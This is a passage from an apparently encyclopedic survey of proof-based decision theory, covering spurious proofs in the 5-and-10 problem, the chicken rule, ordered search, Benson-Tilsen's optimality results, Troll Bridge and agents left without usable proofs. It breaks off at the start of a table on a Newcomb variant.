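Slepnev's first draft concluded that a spurious theorem would make the axioms inconsistent. A reader pointed out that it would only make them unsound. The difference matters in the two-bills world. Suppose the agent uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and its first step tests the ten before the five. This system is consistent, but it proves that everything is provable. It therefore proves that the agent will find a proof that it doesn't take the ten and will take the ten in response, which implies that the agent doesn't take the five. The real agent finds no proof that it doesn't take the ten, but it does find the proof that it doesn't take the five, so it takes the five.

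### Why PA cannot prove the second lemma

Lemma 2 is the claim that certain statements have no proof in PA. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if PA proved Lemma 2, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The argument above uses a stronger system, such as ZFC set theory, which proves that PA is sound. The agent could search for proofs in ZFC instead, but then the argument would require the assumption that ZFC is sound.

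Our proof that the agent takes action 1 doesn't trigger the chicken rule, because the agent consults only PA and our proof isn't a proof in PA. One reader thought the proof undermined itself, since proving that the agent takes action 1 also proves that it doesn't take action 2, which should make the agent take action 2. That would happen if PA proved A() = 1, so the agent's own axioms can never prove which action it will take.

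The level-by-level method shows how the rule produces this ignorance. At level 0 PA appears to rule out every action, so the agent takes whichever action it tests first. At level 1 PA no longer rules out that action, but it still appears to rule out the other, so the agent takes the other. From level 2 upwards PA rules out neither, and the agent compares the real utilities. For the two bills, with the agent that proves its way to the five as a comparison, the bill taken at each level is:

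| Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken rule, testing the five first | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Chicken rule, testing the ten first | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Demski and Garrabrant's agent | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent chooses each action at some level, so PA can't rule out either. The odd behaviour at the bottom levels never happens in reality, but it keeps PA from proving anything misleading about the levels above.

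*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) works through the same cases for two such agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with each agent written as a formula of arithmetic. If PA is inconsistent, both defect. If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, both cooperate. If PA+1 is consistent, neither plays chicken, and a further argument shows that their moves still match. Because the moves match in all three cases, PA can prove that they are equal, so each agent can prove that cooperating yields more than defecting, and both cooperate. Nisan needed only assumptions about consistency, while Slepnev assumed that the axioms are sound. Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev suspected that the theorem would not be needed for a properly symmetric agent, and Nisan later found a proof without it.

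The example also shows that the agent loses little by being unable to prove "I will cooperate". To decide, it needs only statements like "if I cooperate, so will the other player", which it can prove.

### What the oracle buys and what it costs

The oracle removes the arbitrary limit on proof length that Slepnev's 2010 agent needed, and defines the right choice using only the world and the axioms. If PA proves a utility for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest proven utility. The agent does this while being part of a deterministic world, where only one action ever happens.

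A reader pointed out that a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem, without any proofs. But that program would fail in most other worlds, whereas Slepnev's agent needs no changes from one world to the next. Slepnev's agent is meant for "fair" problems, roughly those where the agent's action alone determines the utility. No agent can do well everywhere, because for any agent there is a world that gives it low utility for having its particular source code. Slepnev admitted that he had no strong argument that his agent succeeds on exactly the fair problems. The agent also gives up in any world where PA proves no utility for some action.

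However, nobody can build the agent, because no computer program can decide in general whether other programs halt. Another reader doubted that the oracle made sense, because the agent asks it about programs that themselves consult it. Slepnev answered that the agent only asks whether a particular statement has a proof in PA, which is a question about an ordinary search. Proofs in PA about the agent need to assume very little about the oracle. It seems to be enough that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

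A weaker version does run on a computer. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, noted that an agent has to avoid predicting its own action only until it decides. Suppose the genuine proofs have length at most L, and the agent searches proofs in order of length. Before it acts on any utility, it applies the chicken rule to all proofs up to a length somewhat above 2L. If "A() = 1 implies U() = 0" had a spurious proof of length L or less, joining it to the genuine proof about action 1 would give a disproof of A() = 1 only a few steps longer than 2L. The agent would find this disproof and take action 1, making its conclusion false. Sound axioms can't prove a false statement, so the agent finds no spurious proof before it decides.

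The designer has to know L in advance. A reader added that the margin is part of the agent's code, so increasing it might lengthen the proofs about the agent and therefore increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the genuine proofs never mention the agent's code. Slepnev's agent without proof limits was an attempt to remove the need for the designer to know L.

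In 2023 another LessWrong writer rediscovered the rule under the name "threatening to do the impossible", also without an oracle. In this version, the agent considers one action at a time and goes through proofs in order of length until it finds one that gives the action's utility. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action. If its axioms are sound, any proof that it won't take the action must therefore be longer than the shortest proof of a utility. This blocks spurious proofs that start by proving that the agent won't take the action. A shorter spurious proof of some other kind could still mislead the agent, which Nesov's wider margin is meant to prevent.

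### Searching from the best outcome down

Slepnev's 2011 agent needs the chicken rule because it looks for only one utility per action. If PA ruled out an action, every utility would be provable for it, and the agent might stop at a low one. Ordered search removes the danger by trying the best outcome first. Soares and Fallenstein write it as a procedure that receives a world program and an agent program and returns the best action for that agent:

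```
def UDT(U, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "A() = a implies U() = o":
                return a
    return the first action
```

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program, where the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The procedure first searches for a proof that either action yields 3. The copy makes the same choice as the agent, so the result is 2 if the agent cooperates and 1 if it defects, and no such proof exists. The procedure moves on to 2, finds the proof that cooperating yields 2, and returns "cooperate".

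The procedure can fail badly when the agent program is some other program. Soares and Fallenstein describe a world with the actions High, Med and Low, which yield 3, 2 and 1. They use the procedure to find the best action for the program "const Low", which always returns Low. Suppose the procedure tests Med before High. PA proves that this program never returns Med, so by explosion it proves "A() = Med implies U() = 3". The procedure therefore reports Med as the best action, although High yields more. The same mistake can happen whenever PA proves that the program never takes some action.

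The procedure is safe when it reasons about itself, that is, when A() is the program that runs UDT(U, A) and returns the result. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is such a program. Suppose PA proves that A() is not a. By explosion it then proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list, so the search must succeed in its first round. There are two possibilities:

- The search returns a. Then PA has proved a false statement, which sound axioms never do.
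- The search returns some other action b. Then PA proves that b leads to the best outcome. The agent does take b, so it really gets the best outcome.

So either the agent gets the best outcome there is, or PA doesn't rule out any action. In the second case, PA can't prove two different outcomes for the same action, so no proof misleads the search.

Spurious proofs can still exist under ordered search, but they do no harm. In the world of the two bills, an agent that tests the ten first takes it at every level, so PA proves that it doesn't take the five. PA therefore proves "A() = 5 implies U() = 10", but the agent has already returned 10 by the time it would test the five. If the agent tests the five first, it takes the five at level 0 and the ten at every higher level, just as it would under the chicken rule. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves that taking the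 action implies the best outcome. This gives the agent a reason to take the action, so no separate rule is necessary.

*A simple approach to 5-and-10* arrives at much the same design in a different way. Its agent collects every table of actions and utilities that PA proves correct, and scores each action by the highest utility any of those tables gives it. The true table is among them, so taking the ten scores at least 10. The agent would take the five only if a proven table gave it at least 10. But if the agent took the five, U() would return 5, so that table would be wrong. The agent has to collect all the tables because an agent that stops at the first one can be misled by a spurious table.

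This is the same argument that protected Slepnev's 2010 agent from misleading proofs, with an oracle in place of the length limit. In a reply to the post, Slepnev said that he and his colleagues had also later found they could drop the chicken rule. They had moved from oracles to provability logic, where ordered search is called "modal UDT". A computer can therefore run the agent on any problem that the logic can express. Slepnev called the design "a local peak in the space of ideas" but thought it went no further, because the real world doesn't look like a formula of provability logic. He also thought that two such agents would usually be unable to predict each other and would fail to find the proofs they need.

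### Why an optimal agent has to play chicken

Deliberately refuting one's own predictions is a strange way to make decisions, but *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives a reason to think that a less contrived design doesn't exist, at least for agents with an oracle.

The paper considers agents that test possible utilities for each action in a fixed order and keep the first one that PA proves. If PA rules out an action, they keep the first utility they test for it. Suppose an agent facing the two bills tests 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. At level 0 it assigns 0 to the ten and 5 to the five, so it chooses the five. It makes the same choice at every level, and it actually takes the five.

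Benson-Tilsen proved that an order of testing utilities guarantees the best result if and only if, for every action, the first utility tested is at least as high as any the agent could get. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, that action then appears at least as good as any possible outcome, which has the same effect as the chicken rule.

A later proof by the same author covers the much wider class of agents that learn about the world only by asking the oracle whether PA proves that a given action yields a given utility. Any such agent that gets the best available result in every simple world must play chicken against each action in turn and then take the action with the highest proven utility.

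The idea of the proof is to follow the agent up through the levels:

1. At level 0 the oracle answers yes to every question. The agent has to do something, so it takes some action a.
2. At level 1 the oracle reports only the real utility for a, because any other claim about a was false at level 0. It still answers yes to every question about the other actions.
3. If the agent takes a again, nothing changes at level 2, so it takes a at every level.
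4. If it takes a new action b instead, the oracle reports only the real utilities for a and b at level 2, and the process continues until the agent repeats an action.

Suppose the agent repeats an action before it has taken all of them, and let c be one it has not taken. From then on the oracle's answers stay the same, so the agent never takes c at any level. The oracle keeps answering yes to every question about c, whatever c actually yields. We can therefore change the world so that c yields more than every other action, and the agent will behave exactly as before and still never take c.

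An agent that is optimal in all these worlds must avoid this by taking a new action at each level until none is left. Whenever PA appears to rule out some of its actions, the agent takes one of those. It has some freedom in the order, since its next choice may depend on the utilities of the actions it has already taken.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The world is simple and transparent. The utility depends only on the action, and PA proves what each action pays.
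- There is no highest possible utility. Ordered search shows why this matters. If 10 is the most any world can pay, an agent that provably gets 10 loses nothing by ignoring the other bill.
- The agent halts whatever the oracle answers, including combinations of answers that sound axioms would never produce. Without this assumption there might be an optimal agent that runs forever on some impossible set of answers and never plays chicken.
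- No other agent in the world uses an oracle. PA can't rule out that it is inconsistent and that the other agent's oracle answers yes to everything, so it often can't prove what the other agent will do.

These conditions exclude most interesting decisions. The theorem also requires good results across a class of worlds. A program that always takes the ten chooses optimally between the two bills and never plays chicken, but it fails when the payoffs change. Benson-Tilsen called the 2014 result "some small evidence" that agents who know every logical consequence of their axioms may have to cripple their self-knowledge, and considered this strategy unappealing.

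### Asking about a different agent

Changing what the agent tries to prove also avoids the need for the chicken rule. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes an operator, CounterfactuallyDoing, which resembles the repair with hard-coded copies in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*. The operator builds a new agent that makes a fixed choice in the given situation and otherwise behaves like the original. The original then searches for proofs of what this substitute would receive, and when choosing between the two bills, it takes the ten.

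A commenter agreed that this works here but called it "basically CDT" (causal decision theory), because replacing the agent's choice with a constant is a causal intervention. It might therefore fail on the problems proof search was meant to solve. The proposer replied that the aim was only to let an agent that reasons about itself make very simple decisions, and thought that an extension could also express UDT (updateless decision theory).

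The post acknowledges a failure of this kind in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players can read each other's code. The opponent cooperates only if its cooperation makes the other player cooperate. An agent that uses the operator considers how this opponent would treat a program with a fixed move. The opponent would defect against any such program, so the agent defects too. The post accepts this result on the grounds that an agent should ignore any difference between reliably making a choice and committing to it beforehand.

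## How the repaired agent still misjudges actions it does not take

The chicken rule and ordered search both protect the agent by having it take its actions at different levels of the level-by-level method. PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u" exactly when U() = u at every level where A() = a, so what the agent can prove about an action's outcome depends only on the levels where it takes that action.

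When an agent with the chicken rule chooses between the two bills, it takes the five only at level 0 or only at level 1, depending on which bill it tests first. At either level, it takes the five only because PA falsely "proves" that it doesn't. So to work out the value of the five, which it really rejects, the agent considers only cases in which its own axioms prove something false.

This misjudgment is harmless in the problem with the two bills, because taking the five yields 5 at every level, but it does harm in a world where the payoffs change when the axioms fail.

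### Fallenstein's example

In 2015 Fallenstein constructed such a world. With 10, 5 and 0 for the best, middle and worst outcomes, it is:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    if PA proves "A() is not 1": return 0
    return 10
```

Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, or 0 if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it. Since PA is sound, it never proves this about an agent that does take action 1, so any such agent, such as a program that always returns 1, gets 10.

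An agent that uses ordered search in PA takes action 2. Suppose it tests action 1 first:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does PA "prove" that A() is not 1? | yes | no | no |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Utility | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At level 0 every provability test succeeds. The agent first tests for a proof that action 1 yields 10, so it takes action 1. The world's test succeeds too, and the payoff is 0. At level 1 the agent's first test fails, because action 1 did not yield 10 at level 0. Its next test, for a proof that action 2 yields 10, succeeds because the agent didn't take action 2 at level 0, which made the implication vacuously true there. From level 2 upwards neither action provably yields 10, so the agent tests for a payoff of 5 and finds a proof that action 2 yields it.

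The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where it gets 0, so PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0". Testing action 2 first doesn't help, because the agent then takes action 1 only at level 1, where PA "proves" that the agent doesn't take action 1, and the payoff is again 0.

The agent's mistake is also hard to detect. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein proposed a test for an onlooker to judge whether an agent should have acted differently. An action "leads to" an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and doesn't prove that the agent avoids the action. The test can return "don't know" for two reasons. Either PA rules out the action, so there are no cases to consider, or the action has different outcomes in different cases. If every action leads to some outcome, the agent and its world are "fully informative", and ordered search always takes the best action by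 the test's standard.

Fallenstein's example is fully informative. PA rules out neither action, and it proves that action 1 yields 0 and action 2 yields 5. The agent's choice therefore passes the onlooker's test. By contrast, in a world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't, the agent can't prove what either action yields. It may choose the wrong one, but the test at least returns "don't know".

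Fallenstein distinguishes two ways of judging an agent. We can replace it with a different agent, or ask what would have happened had the same agent acted differently. The distinction bears on a possible objection, that every agent does badly in a world that penalises its particular source code. In such a world, a different agent may escape the penalty, but the same agent would have been penalised whatever it did, so it made no mistake. In Fallenstein's example, however, it seems that the same agent would have got 10 by taking action 1.

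A stronger proof system can help in this world, depending on the order in which the agent tests actions. An agent that uses PA+1 and tests action 1 first takes action 1 and gets 10. If it tests action 2 first, it takes action 1 only at level 2, where PA "proves" that it doesn't take action 1 and the payoff is 0. It therefore really takes action 2. In a similar world that tests for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA, the PA+1 agent fails in either order.

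### The troll under the bridge

*Troll Bridge*, in which Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat, makes the problem easier to picture. An agent wants to get across a river. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in this version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion:

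```
def U():
    if A() == cross:
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        return 10
    return 0
```

Suppose the agent uses ordered search and tests crossing before wading. Let X be the statement "A() = cross implies U() = −10". To apply Löb's theorem, PA must prove that if X is provable, then X is true. So assume that X is provable and that the agent crosses.

1. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0. Otherwise it finds the easy proof that wading yields 0, and wades.
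2. Either of those theorems contradicts X about the result of crossing. PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. By explosion, PA also proves "A() = cross implies U() = 10". This is the first statement the agent looks for, and finding a proof makes it cross. PA can verify all this, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() is −10.

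So if X is provable, crossing yields −10, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. The agent finds that crossing yields −10 and wading yields 0, so it wades.

Demski objects that the agent is certain of an explosion when it ought to be uncertain about what would happen on the bridge. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the wading itself, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA can't prove, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that crossing is safe.

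A reader correctly objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code. If the agent tests wading first, the level method shows that it wades at level 0 and crosses at every higher level, so it actually crosses and gets 10. Demski replied that an agent that chooses well only because of such a detail is still worrying, and that one can adapt the troll to the new agent. Fallenstein's world, which is in effect a bridge with such a troll, penalises action 1 whenever PA proves that the agent won't take it, and the agent fails there whichever action it tests first.

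An agent that weighs risks can also refuse to cross, even though PA is very probably consistent. *Troll Bridge* includes a version for an agent that maximises expected utility and gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves. Its chicken rule makes it take any action to which it assigns probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Crossing then looks worse than wading, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, and it refuses to cross. It would refuse even if the explosion yielded only −0.000001 and a safe crossing yielded 10, because it assigns no probability to a safe crossing. Forcing the agent to cross at random occasionally doesn't help if the troll also blows up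 the bridge on those crossings.

Demski sees this as a catch-22, because spurious proofs can mislead an agent that lacks the chicken rule, but an agent that has it can fall for the argument about the bridge. Dropping the rule is hardly an option, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls, and Benson-Tilsen showed that an optimal agent of this kind has to play chicken.

### Short proofs as a guide

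Eisenstat originally devised the bridge problem, without the troll, to refute a different account of counterfactuals. At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Garrabrant had conjectured that if "P implies Q" has a much shorter proof than "P implies not Q", then Q would really happen if P were true. Participants nicknamed this the "Trolljecture". Garrabrant offered it only as a sufficient condition and deliberately left "much shorter" vague.

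*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* uses the pair of programs described earlier, in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the agent takes it only if PA proves that it yields 10. PA has a short proof that action 1 yields 0. PA has no proof that action 1 yields anything else, because at level 0 the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. So the conjecture gives the wrong answer however one defines "much shorter", and it also implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

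The post locates the error in the step of the proof that goes from assuming the agent takes action 1 to concluding that its search must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10. The step is logically valid, but it runs "causally backwards", since the search causes the action. Causal decision theory avoids such steps by cutting the causal arrows that lead into the action, but nobody has a good equivalent for logical facts.

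The conjecture still fails if the agent searches only proofs up to length n. PA can then prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10. The proof traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2, which makes the implication vacuously true. But this proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the misleading proof grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, so for large n it is far shorter than this one.

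*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea of judging counterfactuals by proof length by adding the consistency of PA as a premise. This premise and "A() = 1" together lead to a contradiction, so every statement can be proved from them, but some proofs are much shorter than others. The proof that U() = 10 is only a few lines long, because the world's code returns 10 for action 1 when PA is consistent. The proof that U() = 0 seems to need Gödel's second theorem and is longer. The shorter proof therefore gives the intuitive answer in this example and in Fallenstein's. Eisenstat then found a counterexample to the revised conjecture too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

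A more direct remedy would be to arrange logical facts in a causal order and let an assumption about the agent's action affect only the facts that come after the action. Eisenstat was pessimistic about finding such an order, because it seemed absurd that 417 × 596 = 248,532 should come either before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. Putting the agent's action first and treating everything that provably follows from it as an effect brings back the same wrong answers.

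### Is the agent wrong?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sound. In one reader's rough summary, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up and the agent had better not cross. Demski accepted this summary as fair and agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, though he didn't find it obviously sane either.

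Another reader argued that the agent is right about itself, because PA really would be inconsistent if an agent with this code crossed. The reader added that the agent needs logical certainty before it takes the risk and isn't to blame that none is available. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory go further and say the agent can reasonably treat the consistency of PA as something its action controls. On their view, the troll punishes good reasoning and the problem is unfair. Demski thinks the case against proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether these defenders are right.

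Eisenstat considered a milder defence, in which counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. We know that PA is consistent and expect the agent to get 10, while someone reasoning within PA doesn't know this and might expect something else. But a lack of knowledge would explain only a missing answer, whereas PA gives a definite answer that is wrong.

Demski's main complaint is that the reasoning is circular. He compares it with a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the next few moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. The player should work out what the move leads to before deciding that it is a bad player's move. In the discussion, Demski conceded that a player may sensibly take a foolish-looking move as evidence of more mistakes to come,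 but he still rejected calling the move foolish *only because* of those later mistakes. He also conceded that the proof-based agent may be reasoning sensibly by this standard, since it has an independent reason never to risk crossing the bridge. The agent that weighs probabilities has no such reason, so Demski considers its refusal simply wrong.

One reader suggested that an observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that the agent's logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent, which is still deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause. This is the usual complaint against evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. In a standard example, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Under evidential decision theory,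 one should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", with inconsistent axioms in place of the lesion.

Soares and Fallenstein also doubt that logical implication correctly describes what would happen if a program gave a different output. Their example is P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It seems true that if P equaled NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. This would still seem true after someone proved that P does not equal NP, but in formal logic the false premise would then imply every other conclusion too. They leave open whether there is any satisfactory general method for reasoning about logically impossible cases.

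### Counterfactuals that need not follow from proofs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski calls the idea behind proof-based agents the "inferential theory". On this theory, an agent predicts what an action would lead to by adding the action to what it already knows and seeing what follows. He thinks the theory is probably wrong, because almost any version of it fails on the Troll Bridge problem. Once the agent has proved that crossing implies disaster, adding "I cross" to its knowledge makes it conclude that disaster would follow.

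An agent that trusts its proofs a little less might cross the bridge. Demski finds that unsatisfactory, because improving the agent's reasoning would then make its decisions worse. He wants an agent that is certain of whatever it has proved and still crosses.

One way to correct these misjudgments is to make counterfactuals independent of proofs. An agent could then prove that crossing implies disaster and still expect a good result if it crossed. This breaks the Löb argument, because PA can no longer prove that a proof of disaster would keep the agent off the bridge unless something had gone wrong with the agent's logic. But Demski argues that the agent's expectations about an action must match what it would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Otherwise, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and is certain to lose money on.

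He therefore proposes that the two kinds of expectation should agree in every situation the agent actually faces, without it having to calculate one from the other. Suppose both expectations for crossing are 10. In the imagined case where the agent has proved that crossing is disastrous, the expectation it acts on can stay at 10, so it still crosses, its logic is consistent, and the bridge holds. The proof of disaster cannot begin, so the two expectations still agree in reality.

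A reader of *Troll Bridge* objected that such an agent must be willing to ignore conclusive proof that crossing is bad, and that a troll could count ignoring the proof as a dumb reason to cross. Demski replied that this troll would punish any agent that doesn't judge actions by logical implication, so refusing to cross would be the right answer. He thought an agent could learn the counterfactuals he wanted by experience, for example by crossing many similar bridges safely, but he had not yet worked out a decision theory that would learn them.

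## What happens when the search finds no usable proof

The agents so far go wrong by acting on a misleading proof, but an agent that acts only on proofs can also go wrong because it has none. In 2012 Fallenstein complained that the best-specified decision theories search for theorems in one particular proof system and "break down and cry" if no theorem gives the utility of some option. Such theories are fine for problems so simple that the agent always finds the theorems it needs. But Fallenstein wanted to model an AI that rewrites its own code, and such an AI works at the limit of what it can prove. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* states the difficulty as a question: given Löb's theorem, how can an AI replace itself with a better one that accepts as much mathematics as the original? If the agent can't prove enough about the new program, it has no theorem about the utility of switching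 to it.

### Five answers to a missing proof

The designs discussed so far respond to missing proofs in different ways:

| Where the agent comes from | What it does when proofs are missing |
|---|---|
| *What a reduction of “could” could look like* | Slepnev doesn't specify |
| *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* | Gives up if any action has no proven utility |
| *A model of UDT without proof limits* | Searches forever if any action has no proven utility |
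| Soares and Fallenstein | Takes the first action on its list if no action has a proven outcome |
| Demski and Garrabrant | Takes the ten unless it proves that the five is worth more |

Slepnev's 2011 agent gives up if it lacks a theorem about any one action, even if it has proved that another leads to an excellent outcome. But an agent that uses Soares and Fallenstein's ordered search takes its default action only if PA proves nothing useful about any action. If PA proves an outcome for just one action, the agent takes that action, however bad the outcome is.

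The theory gives no reason to prefer any of these answers, because the agent ranks actions by what PA proves about them, and a default is an action it takes without such a proof. A designer who knows what the agent will face can sometimes justify a default. FairBot, for example, defects when it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, which protects it from cooperating with a defector. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) considers a similar agent for a game with a third move, "encroach". The agent cooperates if it can prove that both players will cooperate. Failing that, it defects if it can prove that both will defect, and it encroaches if it can prove neither. In both games the designer knows the payoffs and can choose a default to suit them, which isn't possible for an agent meant for many different worlds.

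### A bet on a sentence that PA can't decide

The simplest world in which the default decides everything is a bet on some mathematical sentence G:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if G is true: return 10
        else: return 0
    if G is true: return 0
    else: return 10
```

Suppose PA neither proves nor refutes G, even with extra assumptions about PA's consistency. Suppose also that PA proves nothing about G's provability beyond what it proves for every sentence. Logicians know how to construct such sentences.

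The level-by-level method then needs one change. Each level comes in two versions, one where G is true and one where it is false, and a boxed statement is true only if the statement holds in both versions of every lower level. For an agent that uses ordered search and tests action 1 first, the result is:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test that succeeds | "action 1 yields 10" | "action 2 yields 10" | none |
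| Action | 1 | 2 | the default |
| Utility if G is true | 10 | 0 | depends on the default |
| Utility if G is false | 0 | 10 | depends on the default |

At level 0 every test succeeds, so the agent takes action 1. At level 1 the test for "action 1 yields 10" fails because action 1 yielded 0 in one version of level 0, but the test for "action 2 yields 10" succeeds because the agent never took action 2 at level 0. From level 2 upwards, each action has yielded both 10 and 0 at lower levels, so PA proves no outcome for either and the agent uses its default.

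Any default is wrong for one of the two truth values of G. If the default is action 1 and G is false, the agent gets 0, while a program that always returns 2 gets 10. The constant program does better only by luck, since it has no better information than the agent and would have got 0 if G had been true.

The condition about provability matters, because the agent can do well on some undecidable sentences. Let G be the claim that a certain program halts, and suppose that PA can't decide it. PA proves that if the program halts, then PA proves that it halts, since one can write out the finished run as a proof. In that case the agent's first test would succeed and it would take action 1. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes action 2, the program doesn't halt, so action 2 yields 10. The agent finds this theorem and takes action 2. This is the right choice because the program doesn't halt;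 if it did, PA could prove it.

### A bet on PA's own consistency

Now let action 1 pay 10 if PA is consistent and let action 2 pay 10 if it isn't, with 0 for a losing bet. Fallenstein gave this as an example of a world where PA proves no outcome for either action, so that the default decides. The level method gives a different answer. If the agent tests action 1 first, the levels are:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
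|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is PA consistent? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| First test that succeeds | "action 1 yields 10" | "action 2 yields 10" | "action 1 yields 0" | "action 2 yields 0" |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At level 2 neither action provably yields 10, so the agent starts testing for 0. The agent has taken action 1 only once, at level 0, and it yielded 0, so the test for action 1 succeeds and the agent takes it. PA is consistent at level 2, so the payoff is 10, which removes the apparent proof that action 1 yields 0. From level 3 upwards, only the test for "action 2 yields 0" succeeds, because the agent takes action 2 only at levels where PA is consistent.

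PA therefore proves that action 2 yields 0, the worst outcome, and the agent takes action 2 because of this proof. Fallenstein was right that the agent can end up taking the bad action, but the default does not cause it.

The order of testing changes the result. If the agent tests action 2 first, it takes action 2 at levels 0 and 1, where the payoffs are 10 and 0, and it takes action 1 from level 2 upwards. PA then proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10", and the agent gets 10.

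A program that always returns 1 gets 10 in this world too. Its success depends less on luck than the constant program's success in the bet on G, because mathematicians have good reason to think that PA is consistent. An agent that searched for proofs in PA+1 would also take action 1, whichever action it tested first. However, no added claim about consistency would settle the bet on G.

### When the only proven outcome is a poor one

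Ordered search can choose a bad action even when PA proves that another action is better. A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits* proposed, and later retracted, a world that shows this. The world involves Goodstein sequences, which are sequences of whole numbers that can grow enormously. Every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0, but PA can't prove this.

```
def U():
    if A() == 1 and every Goodstein sequence reaches 0: return 10
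    if A() == 2: return 1
    return 5
```

A reply asked how a program could check a claim about every Goodstein sequence. An ordinary program can't, so the world needs an oracle. Given one, action 1 really yields 10, and PA proves that it yields either 10 or 5. Action 2 yields only 1. An agent that uses ordered search nevertheless takes action 2:

1. PA doesn't prove "A() = 1 implies U() = 10". If it did, the agent's first test would succeed and it would take action 1. PA could verify this, and would then prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.
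2. PA doesn't rule out either action. If it did, ordered search would succeed in its first round and the agent would really get 10. Only action 1 yields 10, so the agent would have to be acting on the theorem that step 1 excludes.
3. PA doesn't prove "A() = 1 implies U() = 5". If it did, the agent would take action 1 and get 10, which would make the theorem false.
4. PA does prove "A() = 2 implies U() = 1". This is the only theorem of the right form, so the agent acts on it and gets 1.

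Slepnev's agent without proof limits also fails. It never finds the theorem about action 1 that it is searching for, so it runs forever, and U() never returns a value because it needs the agent's output first.

The agent fails here because it looks only for exact utilities, not because it lacks information. If it searched for proofs of "U() is at least u" instead, it would find the proof that action 1 yields at least 5 and take action 1. But this change doesn't help with the bet on G, where the highest lower bound PA can prove for either action is 0.

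### Where proofs run out

A proof may be missing because the sentence is undecidable. Soares and Fallenstein also mention that proofs can be missing because of chance, or because other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do. Benson-Tilsen avoids the problem by assuming a transparent world, where the agent finds at least one theorem for every action and so never needs a default.

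Chance is a problem because a theorem of the form "A() = a implies U() = u" names a single utility. Soares and Fallenstein describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the opponent makes the same move as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With their payoffs, cooperating yields 2 or 0 and defecting yields 1 or 3. PA can't prove which, so the search finds nothing. The designer could rewrite U() to return the average payoff:

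- Cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6.
- Defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

These averages are provable, and the agent cooperates. But the designer has to put the right probabilities into the world program. If the agent has to work them out itself, it needs a method of reasoning under uncertainty, which proof search doesn't supply.

Other agents cause trouble even in a world without chance. One example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor puts 1,000,000 in the closed box exactly when PA proves that the agent will take only that box. Fallenstein and Soares studied this case by extending a program that Barasz and colleagues had used to check their results about the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the program, ordered search takes whichever action is its default. This contradicted a proof that Fallenstein and Soares had worked out on a whiteboard, and when they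 rechecked it they found an error.

The levels show how the agent runs out of proofs. Here it tests taking only the closed box before it tests taking both:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
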